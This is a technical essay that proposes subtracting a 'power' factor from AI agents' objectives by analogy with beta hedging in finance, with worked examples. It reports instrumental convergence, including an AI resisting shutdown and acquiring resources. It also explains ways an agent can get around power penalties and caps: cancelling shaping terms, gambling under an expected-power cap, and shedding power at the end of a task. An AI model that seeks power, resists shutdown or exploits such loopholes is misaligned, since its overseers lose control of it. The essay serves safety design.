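# Designing AI objectives neutral to a generic power factor, by analogy with beta hedging

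## How power is measured in agents, and market exposure in portfolios

To make an AI agent's objective power-neutral, a designer subtracts the part of its value that varies with the agent's general ability to get things done. The idea comes from beta hedging in finance. Investors often want to profit from their choice of companies without betting on the whole stock market, so they measure how strongly their shares move with the market and sell an offsetting amount of it. Many AI safety researchers worry about a similar common influence on agents. Money, computing hardware, time and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so agents with quite different goals may all have reason to seek them. Both fields have formulas for the common influence, and the proposal starts from those formulas.

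### What an agent can attain

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states the agent can be in, actions it can take, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

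Suppose a person lives in a village an hour's walk from a railway station and can always walk back. From the station, one-hour trains go to the beach, a museum and a depot, but there are no trains back. The person wants to spend time at the beach, so each hour there gives a reward of 1 and each hour elsewhere gives 0, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per hour. To keep the sums simple, assume that time is unlimited. Someone already at the beach can then collect $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From the station, the same rewards start an hour later and total 9, and from home they total 8.1. From the museum or the depot, the total is 0.

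These totals are the attainable utility of the beach goal: the most value an agent could obtain for a given reward function from a given state. The more common name is the optimal value, and the formula is

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies and the agent starts in state $s$. A museum lover would put the museum at 10 and the beach at 0. But the two people agree about the rest. Both would rather be at the station than at home, and both would rather be at home than at the depot.

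### Instrumental convergence

Agreement of this kind has worried people who think about advanced AI for nearly two decades. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The running example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. It resists shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off, and it tries to acquire space, time, free energy and matter because more of these help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom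 lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom disliked calling an agent's tendency to seek resources a "drive", because the agent may have no urge to seek them. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. An agent can likewise come to pursue resources through planning, even if its reward function has no term for them. The designer then can't remove the tendency by deleting such a term, and has to add something that offsets it.

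Bostrom pointed out some of the thesis's limits. An agent may not find raw resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to use them or if rivals already control them. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* later used decision theory to test whether the thesis holds for agents with randomly selected desires, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenged how heavily arguments for AI catastrophe rely on it.

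### The POWER measure

We can measure how useful a state is for many goals by averaging its attainable utility over those goals. This average is "power" in the general sense. It requires a goal distribution, which is a set of reward functions with a weight on each. If the beach goal and the museum goal in the village each have weight one half, the average attainable utility is 9 at the station, 8.1 at home, 5 at the beach and 0 at the depot.

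Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the same average and find two faults in it. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even for an agent that can do nothing: a dead end worth 0.5 per step has a total value of 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Their corrected measure, which they write in capitals, is

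$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the goal distribution. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the unearned starting reward. The weights on all later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the inverse turns the total into an average reward per step.

| State | Attainable utility, beach goal | Attainable utility, museum goal | Average | POWER |
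|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Home | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Museum | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The beach lover's best state is the beach, which has half the POWER of the station. An agent often has to give up power to reach its goal, much as a buyer has to spend money to get something.

Turner and colleagues work through a more abstract case, in which they draw the reward of every state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a dead end the agent stays put forever, so the POWER is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. If the agent can either remain where it is for good or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, the POWER is the average of the better of two draws, 2/3. In a third case, the agent can visit a neighbour but cannot settle there, and must come back every other step. The POWER is then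 $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$, or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is between the other two values because the agent can use the extra option only half the time.

They also prove that POWER changes little across steps the agent can undo. If the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of possible rewards. Home and the station differ by 0.1, which is exactly that limit. For a more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit would be 0.01. Large changes in power therefore come mostly from moves that are hard to reverse, such as boarding a train that does not come back.

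Each of these POWER values depends on the goal distribution as well as the state. If the distribution contains only a reward for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. The dependence remains a problem for anyone who wants to subtract power from an objective, because changing the goal distribution changes the quantity subtracted.

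Goals can also be combined in ways other than averaging. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which is about the power of a human whom a robot assists, uses a formula that Heitzig and Potham derived from axioms. The formula raises the person's chance of achieving each goal to an exponent $\zeta$, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. The axioms include a preference for reliable success, which requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. Suppose one person is certain of achieving one of two goals and has no chance at the other, while a second person has an even chance at each. A plain average gives both a score of 0.5, but the formula with $\zeta = 2$ gives the first person 0 and the second −1. The hedging proposal could in principle use either method, but the average has the advantage of being in the same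 units as the attainable utilities that go into it, just as a market index's return is in the same units as the returns on its shares.

### Alpha, beta and the market hedge

A share's return is its percentage gain or loss over some period. Returns on different shares tend to rise and fall together, and the single-index model, which goes back to the economist William Sharpe's work in the early 1960s, accounts for this with one common cause. The textbook chapter *William Sharpe's SI Model* writes it as

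$$R_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_M + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return on share $i$ and $R_M$ is the return on a broad market index such as the S&P 500. Beta is the share's exposure to the market: with a beta of 1.2, a market rise of 10 percent lifts the share by 12 percent on average. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero and covers news about the one company, such as an earnings report or the resignation of a chief executive. Alpha is the constant that is left, the average return beyond what the market accounts for. (In tests of Sharpe's pricing theory, as Pan (2021), in *Alpha, Beta, and the CAPM*, sets out, one first subtracts the riskless interest rate from both returns, and the theory predicts an alpha of zero.)

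Beta has a simple formula,

$$\beta_i = \frac{\text{cov}(R_i, R_M)}{\text{var}(R_M)},$$

the covariance of the share with the market divided by the variance of the market. The hedge follows from it directly. Suppose an investor holds one dollar of the share and sells $h$ dollars of the index. The return on the combination is $R_i - hR_M$, and its covariance with the market is $\text{cov}(R_i, R_M) - h\,\text{var}(R_M)$. This is zero when $h = \beta_i$ and at no other value. The multiple $h$ is the hedge ratio.

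To hedge 100 dollars in a share with a beta of 1.2, an investor sells short 120 dollars of the index. If the market falls by 10 percent, the share loses 12 dollars on average and the short sale gains 12. If the market rises by 10 percent, the share gains 12 dollars on average and the short sale loses 12. Selling only 100 dollars of the index would match the dollar amounts but leave the investor with the same market exposure as 20 dollars in the index. Masturzo (2024), in *The Shifting Sands of Alternative Risk Premia Strategies*, an article from an asset manager, warns about matching dollars instead of risk and adds that low correlations measured over long periods can hide such exposures.

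An investor can sell an asset they do not own by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies* (Fung and Hsieh, 2011) describes the terms for single shares. The borrower hands over collateral worth at least the full value of the shares, US rules require a further 50 percent as margin, and the lender can demand the shares back at any time. Selling a whole index is easier with an index futures contract, which *Capital Asset Prices With and Without Negative Holdings* (Sharpe, 1990) counted among the major innovations in finance. Hedging also lowers expected returns, whichever contract is used. If investors expect the market to beat the riskless interest rate by 5 percent a year, selling 120 dollars of it gives up 6 dollars a year on average.

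Investors pay that price because market exposure is cheap to buy elsewhere and skill at picking companies is not. Fung and Hsieh trace the first known hedge fund to around 1949, when A. W. Jones bought some shares and sold others short. Funds of this type typically charge 1 to 2 percent a year plus 15 to 20 percent of new profits. The average fee for ordinary share funds was 0.99 percent in 2008, so clients have little reason to pay a hedge fund's fees for gains that come from a rising market.

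Hedging leaves alpha and the residual, and the residual can be large. The textbook chapter cites Sharpe's rule of thumb that the market explains about 30 percent of the variance of a typical share. If the market's standard deviation is 15 percent a year, a share with a beta of 1.2 has, by this rule, a standard deviation of about 33 percent, and a full hedge reduces it only to about 27.5 percent. If the chief executive resigns and the share drops by 5 percent, an investor with a hedged 100-dollar holding still loses the full 5 dollars. In a large portfolio the residuals mostly cancel out, so market exposure is nearly all the risk left to hedge.

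Sharpe points out in a footnote that the residual is uncorrelated with the market but not necessarily independent of it. Suppose the market returns −10, 0 or +10 percent with equal probability, and the residual in those three cases is −2, +4 and −2 percent. The covariance is zero, but the hedged investor loses money every time the market makes a large move in either direction. The definition of beta also does not guarantee that the residuals of different shares are uncorrelated with each other. That is a further assumption of the single-index model, and when it fails, the shares have other common factors that a market hedge does not remove.

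The long/short funds in Fung and Hsieh's data had an average beta of 0.50, against 0.96 for ordinary share funds, so the typical fund had hedged about half of its market exposure. The funds also had a persistent exposure to the gap in returns between small and large companies. Together, these two exposures accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the funds' returns. Fewer than a fifth of the funds delivered a significant and lasting alpha.

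### The proposal

The hedging proposal treats power as the market and each goal's attainable utility as a stock. A goal's exposure is the average change in its attainable utility per unit change in power. The designer estimates this exposure for the agent's own goal, multiplies it by power, and subtracts the result from the objective. The agent then pursues the goal-specific remainder, which has zero covariance with power over a stated set of states.

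No published paper or post appears to develop this idea as a hedge, and it is best read as a combination of existing parts. The measure of power comes from Turner and colleagues, and the method of calculating exposure comes from Sharpe. Impact penalties, such as the one in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), already subtract a term from an agent's reward to restrain it.

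## Splitting a goal's value into a power part and a remainder

Investors find a share's beta with a regression, which fits a straight line through paired observations of the share and the market. The same method works for goals once attainable utility and power are in the same units. For a reward function $R$ and a state $s$, let

$$A_R(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right).$$

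This is the quantity that Turner and colleagues average over the goal distribution to get POWER. Write $P(s)$ for that average. The designer then chooses a set of states and fits a line for each goal:

$$A_R(s) = a_R + b_R P(s) + e_R(s).$$

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. It gives

$$b_R = \frac{\text{Cov}_s(A_R, P)}{\text{Var}_s(P)}, \qquad a_R = \bar{A}_R - b_R \bar{P},$$

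where the subscript $s$ means that the covariance and variance run over the chosen states, and a bar marks an average over them. The slope $b_R$ is the goal's exposure to power and $a_R$ is its intercept. The residual $e_R(s)$ is the gap between the line and the true value in state $s$. It averages zero over the chosen states and has zero covariance with power there. Subtracting $b_R P(s)$ from $A_R(s)$ leaves $a_R + e_R(s)$, the goal-specific remainder.

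In the village with the railway station, $A_R$ for the beach goal is 1 at the station, 0.9 at home, 1 at the beach, 0 at the museum and 0 at the depot. Power in these places, in the same order, is 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The regression gives an exposure of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0, so the remainder is $A_R - P$, which is +0.5 at the beach, −0.5 at the museum and 0 everywhere else. The beach lover and the museum lover disagreed only about the beach and the museum, so the split has removed everything they agreed on.

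### Why exposures average to one

The exposure of 1 was no accident. The beach and museum goals mirror each other, so their exposures must be equal, and the average exposure over the goal distribution is always 1. The proof uses the fact that the average of several covariances with $P$ is the covariance of the average with $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_R[b_R] = \frac{\text{Cov}_s(\mathbb{E}_R[A_R], P)}{\text{Var}_s(P)} = \frac{\text{Cov}_s(P, P)}{\text{Var}_s(P)} = 1.$$

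The intercepts then average to $\mathbb{E}_R[a_R] = \bar{P} - 1 \cdot \bar{P} = 0$. Averaging the fitted equation over goals in any single state gives $P(s) = 0 + P(s) + \mathbb{E}_R[e_R(s)]$, so the residuals also average to zero across goals in every state. The proof requires power to vary across the chosen states, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. It also requires these averages to use the same goal weights as $P$.

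The same rule holds for stock indices. Zivot (2015), in *Single Index Model*, shows that a portfolio's alpha and beta are the weighted averages of those of its holdings, and the market's beta is 1 by definition. An index that weights every share equally is the closest match to power with equally weighted goals. Fama and MacBeth (1973), in *Risk, Return, and Equilibrium*, used such an index of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They sorted shares into twenty portfolios by beta, and for 1950–54 the portfolios' betas ran from about 0.42 to 1.53, with an average close to 1. Alphas balance out too. The research behind CFA Institute's *luck versus skill in the cross section of mutual fund returns* (2011) assumes that active fund management is a zero-sum game before costs, so one manager's positive alpha comes at the expense of others.

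The share of variance that power explains is more informative than the exposures about whether goals have a common factor. An average exposure of 1 is no evidence of one. Suppose $N$ goals have uncorrelated attainable utilities with equal variances. Each goal still has an exposure of exactly 1, because it makes up $1/N$ of the average. But power explains only $1/N$ of the variance in each goal's attainable utility.

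### Four goals and four states

Suppose there are four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and an agent can stay in any of them for good. Each of four equally weighted goals gives a reward of 1 per step in a different outcome and 0 elsewhere. From each of four states, the agent can reach certain outcomes in one step. A goal's $A_R$ is 1 if the agent can reach the rewarded outcome and 0 if it can't, and power is the fraction of outcomes the agent can reach.

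| Outcomes within reach | Goal a | Goal b | Goal c | Goal d | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| {b, c, d} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Average power is 0.625, so the four states deviate from it by −0.375, −0.125, +0.125 and +0.375. The squares of these deviations sum to 0.3125. A goal's exposure is the sum of each deviation times the goal's value in that state, divided by 0.3125. This equals covariance divided by variance, because the number of states cancels. For goal a, the products are −0.375, −0.125, 0 and +0.375, which sum to −0.125, so its exposure is −0.125/0.3125 = −0.4. The intercept is the goal's average value minus its exposure times average power, or 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1.

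| Goal | Sum of products | Exposure | Intercept | Residual in {a} | Residual in {a, b} | Residual in {b, c, d} | Residual in {a, b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.125 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| c | 0.500 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| d | 0.500 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.3125 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

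The share of variance that power explains is the variance due to power divided by the total variance. A quantity that is 1 in a fraction $m$ of the states and 0 in the rest has variance $m(1-m)$. This is 0.1875 each for goals a and b and 0.25 each for goals c and d, for a total of 0.875. The part due to power is $b_R^2$ times the variance of power. The variance of power is 0.3125/4 = 0.078125, so this part is 0.0125 for goal a, 0.1125 for goal b and 0.2 each for goals c and d, for a total of 0.525. Power therefore explains 0.525/0.875, or 60 percent, of the variance, compared with the 25 percent we would expect from four unrelated goals. The share ranges from 7 percent for goal a to 80 percent for goals c and d.

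The same states reach outcomes c and d, so these two goals still have identical residuals after power is removed. The single-index model assumes that residuals are uncorrelated. That can't hold exactly here, because the residuals add up to zero in every state, so a positive residual for one goal requires a negative one for another. With thousands of goals this effect would be tiny, but clusters like c and d could remain. Fama and MacBeth found similar dependence between the residuals of shares, strongest among shares with high betas and among shares with low ones.

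### What a negative exposure means

A share with a negative beta tends to fall on news that lifts the market. Goal a has a negative exposure, but having more options doesn't make it harder to achieve. An agent that can reach all four outcomes can reach a just as surely as one that can reach only a.

Comparing the states two at a time shows where the −0.4 comes from. The exposure is an average of the slopes between all pairs of states, weighted by the square of each pair's difference in power. Moving from {a} to {b, c, d} adds 0.5 to power, moving from {a, b} to {b, c, d} adds 0.25, and both moves put outcome a out of reach. Moving from {b, c, d} to {a, b, c, d} adds 0.25 and brings a back within reach. In the other three pairs, the agent can reach a from both states, so goal a's value doesn't change. Multiplying each change in power by the change in goal a's value and adding the results gives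 −0.5 − 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.5. The squared changes in power over all six pairs add up to 1.25, so the exposure is −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4.

Goal a's exposure is therefore negative because of the state {b, c, d}, which has a lot of power but lacks option a. Without that state in the set, the exposure would be 0. An agent can't necessarily move between the two states in a pair, but it may have to choose between them. If an agent with all four options has to give up either c and d or only a, giving up a leaves it with more power but makes goal a impossible. Because the exposure is −0.4, a full hedge would subtract −0.4 times power from the objective, which would reward power.

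### Investors choose shares, agents choose states

Both regressions start from a table. An investor's table of returns has a row for each date and a column for each share, and an agent's table of values has a row for each state and a column for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) uses the second layout to train a neural network that can estimate values for new goals. Investors choose which columns to hold and take whatever the next date brings, whereas an agent already has a column, its goal, and chooses among the rows.

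An investor can estimate betas only from past dates, and has to hope that future ones will resemble them. In a test of market hedges, Kim and Zhou (2026), in *EWMA Principal Eigenportfolios of Equity Returns*, estimated betas from the previous 126 trading days and updated them every 21 days. The designer's regression uses states, which have no chronological order, so the designer has to decide which states to include and how much weight to give each. If the designer knows every attainable utility exactly, as in the four-state example, the exposures have no sampling error, but they still depend on that decision.

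Alpha loses its importance when the choice is between rows. The difference in a goal's value between two states is

$$A_R(s) - A_R(s') = b_R\left(P(s) - P(s')\right) + e_R(s) - e_R(s').$$

The intercept has cancelled out. Investors value alpha because it differs between shares and they can buy the shares that have more of it. Goal a has an intercept of 1 and goal c has one of −0.5, but an agent pursuing c can't gain the difference by switching to a, and no choice of state changes either number. The intercepts only reflect that outcome a can be reached even where power is low, while c can't.

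The residual therefore contains all the goal-specific content that can guide a choice. Investors mostly regard a share's residual as noise, and they can shrink it by holding many shares. An agent with one goal is like an investor with one share, except that its designer wants to keep the residual. If two states have equal power, only the difference between their residuals gives the agent a reason to prefer one.

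The largest difference is that agents change their own power. Fama and MacBeth's model, like much of finance theory, assumes that investors are price takers, meaning that their own trades don't move prices, so shorting the index doesn't make the market fall. But almost everything an agent does raises or lowers its power, and it may alternate between the two. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a policy that gains as much POWER as it can in one state and gives up as much as it can in the next.

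This weakens the regression's guarantee. The residual has zero covariance with power over all the chosen states under the designer's weights, but an agent that picks its own states will spend more time in some than in others. Goal a's residual is uncorrelated with power over the four states, but between {a, b} and {a, b, c, d} it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as power rises from 0.5 to 1. An agent that only chose between those two states would still gain from power after the subtraction.

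### The average or the first principal component

The main alternative to a plain average as the common factor is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.) As the single factor in the regressions, it explains at least as large a share of the total variance as any other weighted sum, including the average.

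In the stock market, the two are nearly the same. Kim and Zhou computed the first principal component of the shares in the S&P 500, updating it daily from 2018 to 2026. To keep volatile shares from dominating, they first divided each share's return by its recent volatility. On a typical day all the weights were positive, and the component explained a median of 29 percent of the variation in these rescaled returns. The portfolio they built from it had a correlation of 0.993 with a fund that holds all the companies in equal amounts, and 0.925 with one that weights them by market value. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports a similar result for a single sector, where all the weights were positive and the component had a correlation of 0.99 with the equally weighted average.

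The extra work of finding the component also made little difference to hedging. Kim and Zhou hedged a thousand random 50-share portfolios and found that the component removed 92.2 percent of the variance on average, compared with 91.9 percent for the equally weighted fund and 79 percent for the fund weighted by market value. When they tilted the portfolios towards heavily traded shares, the equally weighted fund removed 83.7 percent and the component 83 percent.

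The four-state example turns out quite differently. The first principal component explains about 75 percent of the variance, compared with 60 percent for power. Its weights are −0.37 on goal a, 0.37 on goal b and 0.60 each on goals c and d. To get a state's score, add up the weights of the outcomes within reach:

| Outcomes within reach | Power | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.25 | −0.37 |
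| {a, b} | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| {b, c, d} | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The component scores {b, c, d} above {a, b, c, d}, although an agent in the second state can do everything that an agent in the first can and also reach a. The component therefore doesn't measure power. The average can't rank the first state above the second, because in this example making another outcome reachable never lowers any goal's attainable utility.

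When all the correlations are positive, all the weights in the first principal component are positive too, and it behaves like an average. This is true of Zivot's four example shares (Boeing, Nordstrom, Microsoft and Starbucks), whose correlations with each other were between 0.13 and 0.40 from 1998 to 2012. But goal a is negatively correlated with the other three goals, so its weight is negative. Turner and colleagues mention earlier speculation that the optimal value of a state correlates strongly across reward functions. If that is right for the goals a designer cares about, the two definitions will mostly agree.

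Schaul and colleagues used three factors to approximate the values of many goals in a grid of four rooms, with a method closely related to principal components analysis. The first factor seemed to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in. A square in a corner is further from most destinations than one in the middle, so the first factor could plausibly be a measure of power.

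The component also has two practical drawbacks. *Betas, Benchmarks and Beating the Market* (2018) points out that its weights on shares grow roughly in proportion to their volatility, unless one rescales the returns first, as Kim and Zhou did. Goals c and d likewise get large weights partly because their values vary more across the four states. The component's sign is also arbitrary, since reversing all the weights leaves the variance unchanged. In an agent's objective, a reversed sign would turn a penalty on power into a reward for it. Kim and Zhou fixed the sign by rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

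Economists often use averages to estimate common factors that they can't observe. *On Selection of Cross-Section Averages in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) gives the usual justification, that averaging many series nearly cancels out their individual parts. If there are several factors, one average isn't enough, and using too few generally makes the estimates unreliable. The hedging proposal defines power as the average, so it has no hidden factor to estimate. A designer who wants to remove power should therefore subtract the average, even where a principal component explains more of the variance. A designer who wants to remove as much shared variation as possible should use the component instead, and may need a second one for clusters such as goals c and d.

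## Turning the split into an objective

The regression estimates how much power to subtract, but the designer still has to choose where to apply this hedge. The designer can add a penalty to each step's reward, correct the scores of the agent's options when it chooses between them, or cap expected power. The same agent can behave differently under each method, and the most obvious penalty has no effect on its behavior.

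### A charge that cancels out

A natural idea is to charge the agent for increases in power and pay it back for decreases. When it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it pays $k(\gamma P(s') - P(s))$, where $k$ sets the size of the charge and $\gamma$ discounts the next state's power like anything else that is one step away. Over $T$ steps the payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t k\left(\gamma P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right) = k\left(\gamma^T P(s_T) - P(s_0)\right).$$

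Every state between the first and the last appears twice. The power of $s_1$, for example, enters as $+\gamma P(s_1)$ when the agent arrives and as $-\gamma P(s_1)$ when it leaves. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T P(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and the total becomes $-kP(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started and so can't affect which policy is best.

In the village with the railway station, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 1$, and that a person starts at home, where power is 0.9. If they stay at home, they receive −0.09 every hour, for a discounted total of −0.9. If they go to the beach, they receive 0 for the walk to the station, −0.55 for the train ride and −0.05 for each hour after that, which also gives a discounted total of −0.9. If they go to the depot, they receive 0, then −1, then 0 from then on, and the discounted total is again −0.9.

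*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) derives the result in the same way and credits it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Terms of this form are called potential shaping, and they are usually used to give a learning agent hints. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the mishap that prompted the 1999 paper. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the rewards. Potential shaping prevents this because no loop can raise the total reward, but the same property makes it useless as a hedge.

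Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other term added to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Jenner and colleagues extended this result. Any other penalty on power will therefore change the optimal policy for some goal in some environment.

Updating the estimate of power during training doesn't stop the penalty from cancelling out. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko showing that the terms cancel even if the potential changes at every step, provided that each state's potential is the same on arrival and on departure. Tasks with a fixed end are an exception, because the last term may remain. After ten steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent would lose about $0.35k$ per unit of power it still held, so it would have a reason to shed power just before the end. Designers of hints avoid this by setting the potential to zero in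 every final state.

Testing a hedge by looking at the agent's values can also mislead. Suppose the designer adds $k(\gamma P(s') - P(s))$ to the reward instead of subtracting it. The attainable utility of every state $s$ then falls by $kP(s)$, and the right $k$ makes its covariance with power zero. The values look fully hedged, but a hedge has to change how actions compare with each other. This one shifts the value of every action available in a given state by the same amount, so the agent makes exactly the same choices as before.

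### Charging for the level of power

Dropping the discount factor from the charge is enough to change behaviour. The new charge splits into two parts:

$$k\left(P(s') - P(s)\right) = k\left(\gamma P(s') - P(s)\right) + k(1-\gamma)P(s').$$

The first part cancels out over time, as before. The second penalizes the level of power in each state the agent enters. The discounted weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so in total the agent loses $k$ times a weighted average of its future power, minus a constant. In the village with $k = 1$, the totals are now 0 for staying at home, −0.35 for going to the beach and −0.8 for going to the depot.

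To match a hedge ratio $h$ from the regression, the designer has to rescale $k$, because rewards add up over all steps while $A_R$ and $P$ are averages per step. The right value is $k = h\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $9h$ in the village. The agent then behaves as if its reward in each state were $R(s) - hP(s)$.

The beach goal has an exposure of 1. With $h = 1$, an hour at the beach is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, an hour at the depot is worth 0, and an hour at the station is worth −1. The agent still walks to the station and takes the train to the beach, because the hours at the beach outweigh the hour at the station. With $h = 3$, an hour at the beach is worth −0.5. The agent has become averse to power, and its best plan is to take the train to the depot and stay there, even though the designer wanted it to go to the beach.

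### Correcting scores at the moment of choice

If an agent has already learned how valuable its options are, the designer can avoid retraining it by subtracting $h$ times the power of the state each option leads to from that option's value. But the agent then judges one step at a time. At home, the beach lover scores staying at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and walking to the station at 1 − 1 = 0. It has no reason to set out, although the beach is two hours away and has a remainder of +0.5. An agent whose rewards include the power penalty can plan through the station, because it counts the later hours at the beach.

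In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on ten text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels harmful and power-seeking actions. They took agents trained only to score points and mixed their action probabilities with those of a classifier that favoured actions without an unwanted attribute. A weight $\alpha$ set the classifier's share. The power score in these games covers physical energy, money, and influence over others' well-being and social status, and is scaled so that a random player gets 100.

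| Agent | Power | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| Classifier weight 0.5 | 96.4 | 15.6 |
| Classifier weight 1 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| Penalty on harmful actions during training | 106.3 | 27.7 |

The two middle rows average over agents that Mujtaba and colleagues steered on one attribute each. At a weight of 0.5, the agents sought less power than a random player but kept only about a fifth of the points gained through training. A weight of 1 ignores the goal altogether, whereas a full hedge would keep the goal-specific part.

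The last row shows an earlier design by the benchmark's creators, which subtracted a penalty from the scores of harmful actions while the agent was learning. It removed 90 percent of the extra power and kept nearly 90 percent of the extra points. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the result fits the village example. An agent that learns with a penalty can find another route to its goal. If the penalty is applied only when the agent chooses an action, the agent is still using values calculated as if there would never be a penalty.

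### Capping expected power

A cap requires no estimate of the goal's exposure. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the standard framework, in which the best policy has the highest expected return among those that respect the cap. Training often enforces the cap with a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while the agent is below it.

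Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should prefer caps to fixed penalties when a requirement is not negotiable. A penalty sets how much one aim counts against another, and the designer learns only after training how far the requirement has been met. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that left a neural network with about half of its parameters.

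They also show that a cap on power can select some options that no fixed penalty can. Suppose three options have power 0, 0.5 and 1, and contribute 0, 0.4 and 1 to the goal. With power capped at 0.5, the middle option is best. With a penalty of $k$ per unit of power, the options score 0, $0.4 - 0.5k$ and $1 - k$. The most powerful option wins if $k$ is below 1, and the powerless one wins if $k$ is above 1. At $k = 1$ these two tie at 0, and the middle option scores $-0.1$.

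The agent can get around a cap on *expected* power by gambling. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a theorem that, with one cap on an expected quantity, some optimal strategy is a random mixture of two deterministic ones. Here the agent can toss a coin between the most powerful option and the powerless one. Its expected power is then 0.5, which respects the cap, and its expected value is also 0.5, which beats the middle option's 0.4. To prevent the agent from having full power half the time, a designer has to cap the power of each state it may enter.

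A cap also doesn't make an agent neutral, because below the cap the agent has as much reason to seek power as it would without one.

### Full, partial and one-sided hedges

In the regression, subtracting $hP$ from a goal's attainable utility leaves an exposure of $b_R - h$. A full hedge, $h = b_R$, removes the exposure, while a partial hedge of $h = b_R/2$ leaves half of it, roughly as the typical long/short fund does with its market exposure.

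A one-sided penalty subtracts $k$ times the increase in power from the agent's reward when $P(s')$ exceeds $P(s)$, and adds nothing when power falls. This compares each state with the previous one, whereas impact penalties often use a baseline such as doing nothing. The beach lover loses $0.1k$ on the walk from home to the station and nothing on the train. The main advantage of this version is that the agent never has a reason to go to the depot just to get rid of power, however large $k$ is.

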